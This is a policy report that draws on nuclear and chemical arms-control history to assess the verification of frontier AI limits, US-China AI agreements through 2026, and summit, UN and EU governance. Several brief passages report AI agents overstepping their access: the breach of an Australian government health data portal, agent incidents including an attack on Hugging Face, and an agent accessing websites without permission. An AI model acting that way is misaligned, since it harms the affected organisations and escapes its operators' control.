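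The superpowers reduced the problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States at first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed permanent inspection at one missile factory in each country, and American engineers designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

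This is good evidence that the fear of exposure has blocked agreements, but the model assumes that a state caught cheating will suffer for it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators to protect the agreement. That would greatly weaken deterrence. In the example, if the other side punished only half of the violations its monitors discovered, the monitors would have to discover every violation.

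### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came while only the United States had them. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States made the first offer, but it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls were introduced.

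The United States' Baruch Plan would have given other countries access to nuclear energy through an international authority. Inspectors could have monitored mines and enrichment plants, which are large, but only if Moscow had opened its territory to them. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

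Historians give several reasons for the failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the failure to growing hostility, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Both may be right, but the second reason applies more directly to AI, since a freeze today would leave the United States ahead of China.

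Even governments that want to cooperate bargain over who gets the better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling and argues that two sides must be willing to make a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and messages between their leaders sometimes took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. Neither had to go first or give up a weapon, and they didn't need inspections because each could see whether the messages arrived. The hotline also lowered the risk of accidental war for other countries.

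In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. This was a small first move, because he could reverse it at once. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside its rival's territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris.

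Underground tests were harder to identify because some looked like earthquakes on a seismograph. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures reflected political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, rather than scientific calculations. The two governments also disagreed about other details, and the treaty left underground tests out.

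More than a hundred countries joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which gave them cleaner air by reducing the radioactive fallout that atmospheric tests spread around the world. France refused to join and continued atmospheric tests until 1974, and China did the same until 1980. The superpowers moved their tests underground, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The Cuban missile crisis probably made agreement more urgent, but the governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958 and already had a proposal to return to.

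### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland began campaigning for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. The United States presented a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own the following month. They disagreed mainly about an American plan for a NATO nuclear force, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. After Washington dropped the plan, the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank until January 1968. The treaty opened for signature that July.

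A small country proposed the norm, and two rivals turned it into a treaty without either having to restrain itself first. The rivals also gave up very little, because they did not have to open their arsenals to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons, to check that nobody diverts it to make bombs. The nuclear powers therefore avoided the conflict between transparency and security that had blocked other agreements.

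In return for forgoing nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and tested a bomb. Iraq was a member when it hid its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

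One work in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. By analogy, the United States and China might agree fairly easily to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else, but such an agreement would not limit their own systems.

### The chemical weapons accords

In April 1987 Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. That December the United States instead began producing a new type, ending an eighteen-year pause in production. In June 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each, with inspectors checking the destruction.

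The 1990 chemical weapons accord never took effect, but it committed the United States and the Soviet Union, which held the two largest stockpiles, to deep cuts while some forty governments were negotiating a worldwide ban. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush also dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making the weapons had joined the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and 130 states signed it within three days.

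Civilian factories use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers, so a closed deal would not have worked. Inspectors from a new international organisation watched countries destroy their stocks and now visit chemical plants. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of any suspect site, though the host may cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it backed away from the idea after the Soviet Union accepted it, much as it did over missiles.

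Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention entitled states to help if they were attacked with chemical weapons, and let them keep buying chemicals that members may not sell to outsiders. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. Members also have the right to demand a surprise inspection, but none was willing to use it in the convention's first 25 years.

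### Frontier AI under the same conditions

Frontier AI does badly on Lamberth and Scharre's first test because governments expect it to be very valuable. How it does on the other tests depends on what an agreement would limit. A limit on training runs above a certain number of operations would have a clear boundary, which a ban on "AI" in armed forces would lack.

Inspectors could also monitor such a limit by counting chips and data centres, as the draft ban on superintelligence assumes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that AI chips come from a more concentrated industry than nuclear materials. Each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI, and a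 treaty that would let only countries with certified rules import advanced chips. Access to chips would give other states a reason to join, as access to nuclear technology did. This incentive would be weaker for China, which is working hard to make its own chips.

A trained model is much harder to control than the chips. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that anyone with access can copy. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model on 4chan, although Meta had tried to restrict access. Lamberth and Scharre add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An agreement therefore has to take effect before training ends. Daley points out that monitors who discover a banned run after the developer has copied the model have found out too late to prevent the copying.

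Most data centres also have mixed uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma of states that want to restrict a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. Daley uses their contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He places data centres in between because they are large and visible, but one building may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checked its chips might also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power and how a laboratory trains its models.

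Private ownership can both hinder and help an agreement. Governments would sign it, but developers, cloud companies and chipmakers would have to do much of the work, and each has trade secrets to protect. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites with no security role, in countries where much is already public. American data centres that serve only commercial customers would fit this description better than most Chinese sites, so China may have more to fear from the same inspection.

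AI can also change faster than states can negotiate limits on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost three years to get from the first American draft to signature. Other developers released open models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 14 months after it appeared. Negotiators could agree on a limit and find that it no longer covered the systems that had worried them. Some recent models also become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not restrict.

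### What inspectors could check today

Several ways of finding large data centres rely on tools that already exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, the records of companies that supply specialised equipment, and inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Security cameras, which are already standard in data centres, could show whether anyone moved or tampered with the chips.

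Inspectors with access to a data center can count its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes matching each chip to a unique identifier and comparing the site's electricity use with what its chips should need. If the declared chips should draw 50 megawatts and the site draws 65, undeclared chips may account for the difference. But electricity use does not show what the chips were computing. Splitting prohibited work among many small sites would make it harder to find, though whistleblowers and records of each chip's path from factory to owner might still expose it.

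Checking what the chips have done will require new technology. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is occupied, but not what it is computing. Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered the chips, which would be easy only if manufacturers had built in features that reveal tampering. They could probably confirm that a data centre was secure against chip theft, but would find it harder to confirm that its model weights were secure.

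Monitoring systems lack what Daley calls "filterability", the ability to give inspectors the answer they need and nothing else, and to let the inspected state confirm this. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement, against a hostile intelligence service. Even routine reports on chip use could reveal a laboratory's schedule when combined with satellite images, hiring records and scientific papers, and future AI systems may extract more from the same data.

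Better monitoring may make a government less willing to accept it. Daley describes a circle in which a state that fears spying shares less, the other side grows more doubtful, and the other side's politicians demand more access. Something similar happened with the nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was difficult to do, but opponents of a full ban treated it as proof that no treaty could be safe.

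The most promising first step is probably a modest rule that Daley considers, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Both could keep building without taking each other by surprise. A limit on the runs themselves would need stronger proof of compliance, because each side would have more to gain by cheating.

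### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz also points to the difficulty of detecting software, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

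Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also question whether states would accept the monitoring that a limit on superintelligence needs. They expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China which suggests that joint research could be difficult too, because more complex safety technology required each side to risk more sensitive information and to have more trust.

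Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also a lesson. The critics are right that trained models have no real equivalent among bombs or missiles. They are less convincing about training, as long as it requires enormous data centres and chips from a handful of companies.

The most serious difference between nuclear and AI agreements may be strategic. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, since neither superpower could hope to win a war. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival of dangers, even with better sensors. Its leaders would share warnings only if they saw the race as an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

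Governments can work on verification before they agree to any limits. From 1976, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and the superpowers were still testing for much of that time. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later drew on the group's work. Daley thinks AI verification would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin with separate national trials or unofficial meetings of scientists. Washington and Beijing could take part without promising to limit AI.

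## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Their leaders have also agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the US government, any major military action. They have not agreed on limits to what their developers may build. The two governments' accounts of the meetings do not always match.

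### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute in Washington, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and said the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks and governance of AI, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (CCTV News, 2026).

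That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The Chinese version, reported by CCTV News, uses nearly identical terms, and both versions add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. These were separate summaries of a conversation, and neither government signed anything.

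The United States had already made the nuclear promise by itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar promises that year. The United States therefore moved first and China later matched it, but the promise required very little of either country. No president wants to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so China gave up nothing by agreeing and might have done so without the American example. The promise also does not cover AI that advises a president, such as a system that interprets radar warnings, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

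### The agreement to open a dialogue

Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

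The two governments described the purpose differently. Guo said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance for everyone's benefit. Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar aim when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

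It is unclear which side suggested the dialogue. The Daily Signal, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported before the summit that both sides were considering regular talks. Possible topics were models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools.

The concessions around the summit concerned trade. The United States had eased export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The American concession gave China access to more computing power, so if anything it sped up the AI race.

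Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. Separating the two would also make a bargain harder, because access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer China in return for a limit.

The talks then took four months to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported a plan to hold them in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The two teams discussed AI that month during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

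### The incident channel

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards to keep the technology under human control, and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

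The White House fact sheet on the summit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not specifically machines that outperform people. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on 29 September he ordered the US government to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said that Xi had agreed to use the term, but CCTV News describes the same arrangement as an artificial intelligence dialogue. Otherwise the two accounts agree on what the governments promised.

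The channel seems to have been mainly an American project. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that Bessent focused on it in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) says the two sides had already discussed notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

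Accounts differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television by early October that he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Bessent still spoke of setting it up, and on 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were due to be settled in the coming days. The White House had not specified a start date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose.

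Without those details, the channel lets a government warn its rival but doesn't require it to. American specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Australian government's health data portal would meet Triolo's threshold if it happened in China or the United States, but probably not Chan's.

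Triolo also thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, neither government may know about an incident in time to warn the other. The Cold War hotline needed no such rule, because the leaders at either end controlled the weapons they were worried about. But an AI incident may begin inside a company that has not noticed it, as OpenAI did not notice the Australian breach for about two months.

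### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that Washington had begun the dialogue "at President Trump's direction". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Testing before release is one of the main norms proposed for frontier AI, but exchanging practices would not commit either country to require such testing.

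Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people would take part in every military decision made with AI, and that AI would not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This narrower rule covers only the start of a large operation, and would permit a drone to choose its own targets once the operation was under way.

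Neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's summary in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which does not mention military decisions. China may have accepted the principle that Bessent described, but other governments cannot hold China to it without a published text.

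Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also told NBC that they favoured at least minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

Definitions matter because a person can be "involved" without controlling anything. CCTV News recounts a September CNN report that American forces on a naval patrol were preparing to board a merchant ship after a chatbot used by an intelligence analyst misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer then rechecked the analyst's report and found that it was produced with AI. People were involved at every stage, so the boarding would have satisfied the principle if it had gone ahead.

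Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. He said that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to shorten human review. American policy is moving in the same direction. In September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in the armed forces have not passed, Frudd reports. Also in September, American delegates in Geneva helped remove a requirement for human checks on targets from a draft text on autonomous weapons.

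| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Written record | Who seems to have proposed it | What either side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | A principle: people control the use of nuclear weapons | Two separate summaries with nearly the same wording | United States, which had made the promise in 2022 | Nothing it was known to want |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To talk | A Chinese announcement and American interviews | Unclear | Nothing on AI |
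| Washington, September 2026 | To talk regularly and set up an incident channel | Two separate accounts with the same main promises | United States, for the channel | Nothing yet, though using the channel would mean disclosing incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A principle: people take part in major military decisions | None for the principle, only Bessent's description | Unclear | Nothing that outsiders can identify |

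### The race alongside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China can still buy the H200 under licence. Bessent said China was ordering few because it wanted to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

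China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Xi met Trump at the airport, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. One of China's most effective countermeasures would be to use its near-monopoly on rare earths and other minerals that technology companies need. Its rare earth exports to the United States are still about 75% below their level before it introduced controls.

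Chip controls slow a rival without its agreement, and they restrain the United States much less than a limit on its own developers would. They could still make such a limit easier to accept, because a country with a larger lead risks less by pausing. But Trump and Bessent present the lead as something to keep. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". In September Trump had put the American lead at a year or more and ruled out "brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

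China has shown no interest in a slowdown either. In May, Guo put AI's development before its governance, and a country trying to catch up has an obvious reason to keep going. Each new chip restriction also gives China more reason to make its own chips, and once China succeeds, Washington can no longer offer chips in exchange for a limit.

### What analysts on each side expect

Dodge and Hochberg of the National Institute for Public Policy argue that Beijing would use an agreement on AI to cheat. There is some precedent. In September 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye counted fewer intrusions over the following year, though the decline had begun before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

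The objection is strongest against a limit on training that could be broken in secret, because the cheater could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. It is a good reason to insist on verification, but it applies less to what the two countries have agreed so far. A government gains little by breaking a promise to talk. It could abuse the incident channel by hiding its own accidents while learning about its rival's, but the United States would lose little by sending a warning it wanted China to have anyway. The principle on military decisions would be easy to break in secret, so neither side can safely assume the other will keep it.

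Former American officials make a related argument for the talks, that dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. If they are right, Chinese officials have the same reason to listen, but this also gives them a reason to say little themselves.

Some Chinese analysts want the United States to take the first step. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants American companies to disclose the risks of their systems first. A reasonable argument for this order is that the companies with the most capable systems will probably encounter new dangers first. Disclosure would also be a much smaller first step than a pause. But detailed disclosures could reveal how a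 system works or how to misuse it, and Chinese developers would have no obligations at the start.

In the United States, OpenAI has already published accounts of several incidents with its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, for its own reasons and without waiting for China to do the same. If Beijing responded by having Chinese developers publish comparable accounts, that would be some evidence that disclosure by a leader can prompt others to disclose.

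Other Chinese analysts doubt that Washington wants a real bargain. One of them, Chen, told Asia Times that the United States would not compromise on technology access or export controls. He described the US overture as a tactic before the midterm elections in early November and predicted that Washington would contain China more openly afterwards. The new chip restrictions came about two weeks after the vote, consistent with his prediction. But they also followed spying allegations connected with Nvidia, which could have led to the restrictions on their own.

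Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In remarks that VOA reported, he argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with talks on how each country sees those risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

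McGuire's view fits the record better than the more hopeful accounts of Shenzhen, since after the September summit the two sides added an oral principle but published no threshold for the incident channel. His explanation also suggests that the ceiling could move. China's leaders might see less to gain from racing if their country drew level or fell too far behind to catch up, although falling behind could also make them more afraid of what the leading country would do.

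### Has either country led?

The United States led on human control of nuclear weapons, which it promised before China did, and apparently on the incident channel, which it pressed for. Neither step restrained American AI developers. China has more consistently advocated human control of AI in public, while Trump has alternated between supporting guardrails and attacking regulation. But Xi has not offered a limit on Chinese systems, and a country in second place gives up little by calling for common restraint if it would also hold back the leader.

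The United States and China have moved roughly together on dialogue and warnings, though Washington has proposed more. Neither has led on limiting frontier development, so their record offers no evidence of whether other states would follow a leader that gave something up. It does show that two rivals can agree on procedures while they race, as long as neither has to slow down.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for that meeting. Trade may take up most of the time, because the leaders still must settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce, AsiaOne reports. A written list of incidents that require a warning, or a shared definition of a "major"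 military action, would go further than anything they have agreed so far.

The politics may become harder after that. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and they too want tighter controls on technology exports, according to CNN. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, advises American clients to treat the G20 as their last chance to make requests of Beijing. But at least one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If many of her colleagues came to agree, the new Congress could press for restraint at home while making it harder to offer China anything in return.

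## How AI commitments spread through summits, the UN and regional law

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. They have made their AI commitments at summits, at the UN and, in Europe, through binding law. Many had made none until recently. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the main initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. The United States backed most of these efforts at first and turned against several in 2025, so they offer some evidence of what a leading state's support adds to a candidate norm.

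### Four summits

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). They agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but did not commit to any specific rules.

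Afterwards, Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes, and the participants commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which may have mattered more than the declaration. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise a closed discussion of AI governance from July 2026 in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They report that California's rules on AI incidents drew on the scientific report, and that participants in the discussion saw its categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) in Chinese AI law. The participants spoke anonymously, so this is hard to check. If they are right, legal systems in the United States and China have borrowed the same description of the risks, although the two countries have not agreed on how to respond to them.

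South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, agreed to define the level of risk at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. They were to do this before the following summit. Sixteen companies made separate safety promises. The governments never set the thresholds, and the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained none.

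France and India chaired the Paris meeting, and about sixty countries signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This time China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. France had already moved safety well down the agenda, but the weaker text was not enough to win American support. Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech, and the US government seems to have disliked what the statement put in place of safety.

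The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a declaration that the United States could accept. More than ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which the technology news site MeriTalk describes as close to the Trump administration's position. India may have chosen this wording to please Washington, but it also had its own reasons to avoid strict rules, since it wants to build an AI industry.

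The number of signatories roughly tripled in just over two years, while the commitments became vaguer. The number grew partly because India invited far more governments to its summit than the thirty or so that Britain invited to Bletchley.

American practice has changed less than American diplomacy. The United States opposes an international duty to test AI models but still accepts some testing at home. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US safety institute, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to thirty days of access to a new model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and that the order never mentions testing.

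### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United States helped bring AI to the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote an American draft resolution on safe AI for development, and that July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Neither resolution created an institution, but in August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it.

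In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. By then the United States openly opposed the panel, and its delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have been enough to stop the panel.

The panel finished its first report in three months. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It finds that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

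The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar, one of the co-chairs, hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The meeting produced nothing comparable to the UN Charter, which governments signed in San Francisco in 1945. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general appeals for cooperation and concrete measures, but no new obligation. The United States sent an adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

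The weak result had causes besides American reluctance. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many poorer countries worry more about being left out of AI than about its most extreme risks. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

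The panel has a three-year term, but the Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the July discussion agreed that any such forum would have better prospects if the United States were involved. They expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models.

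China and the United States are also recruiting countries to groups they lead. In July, 29 states, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. In June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and mineral supply chains. Jacob Helberg, an American official, said there that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States is promoting a competing norm and can offer access to its frontier models to countries that accept it. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted assurances that they would keep that access.

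### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act allows a regulator to punish a frontier developer, which no summit declaration does. Since August 2025 any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document how it built the model, inform the firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models.)

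The Act places further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the training limit proposed in the draft ban on superintelligence. Developers must notify the European Commission, test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

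The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and remove a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

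### How a market can spread a rule

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect." Companies may follow a European rule everywhere to avoid running two versions of a product, or other governments may copy the law.

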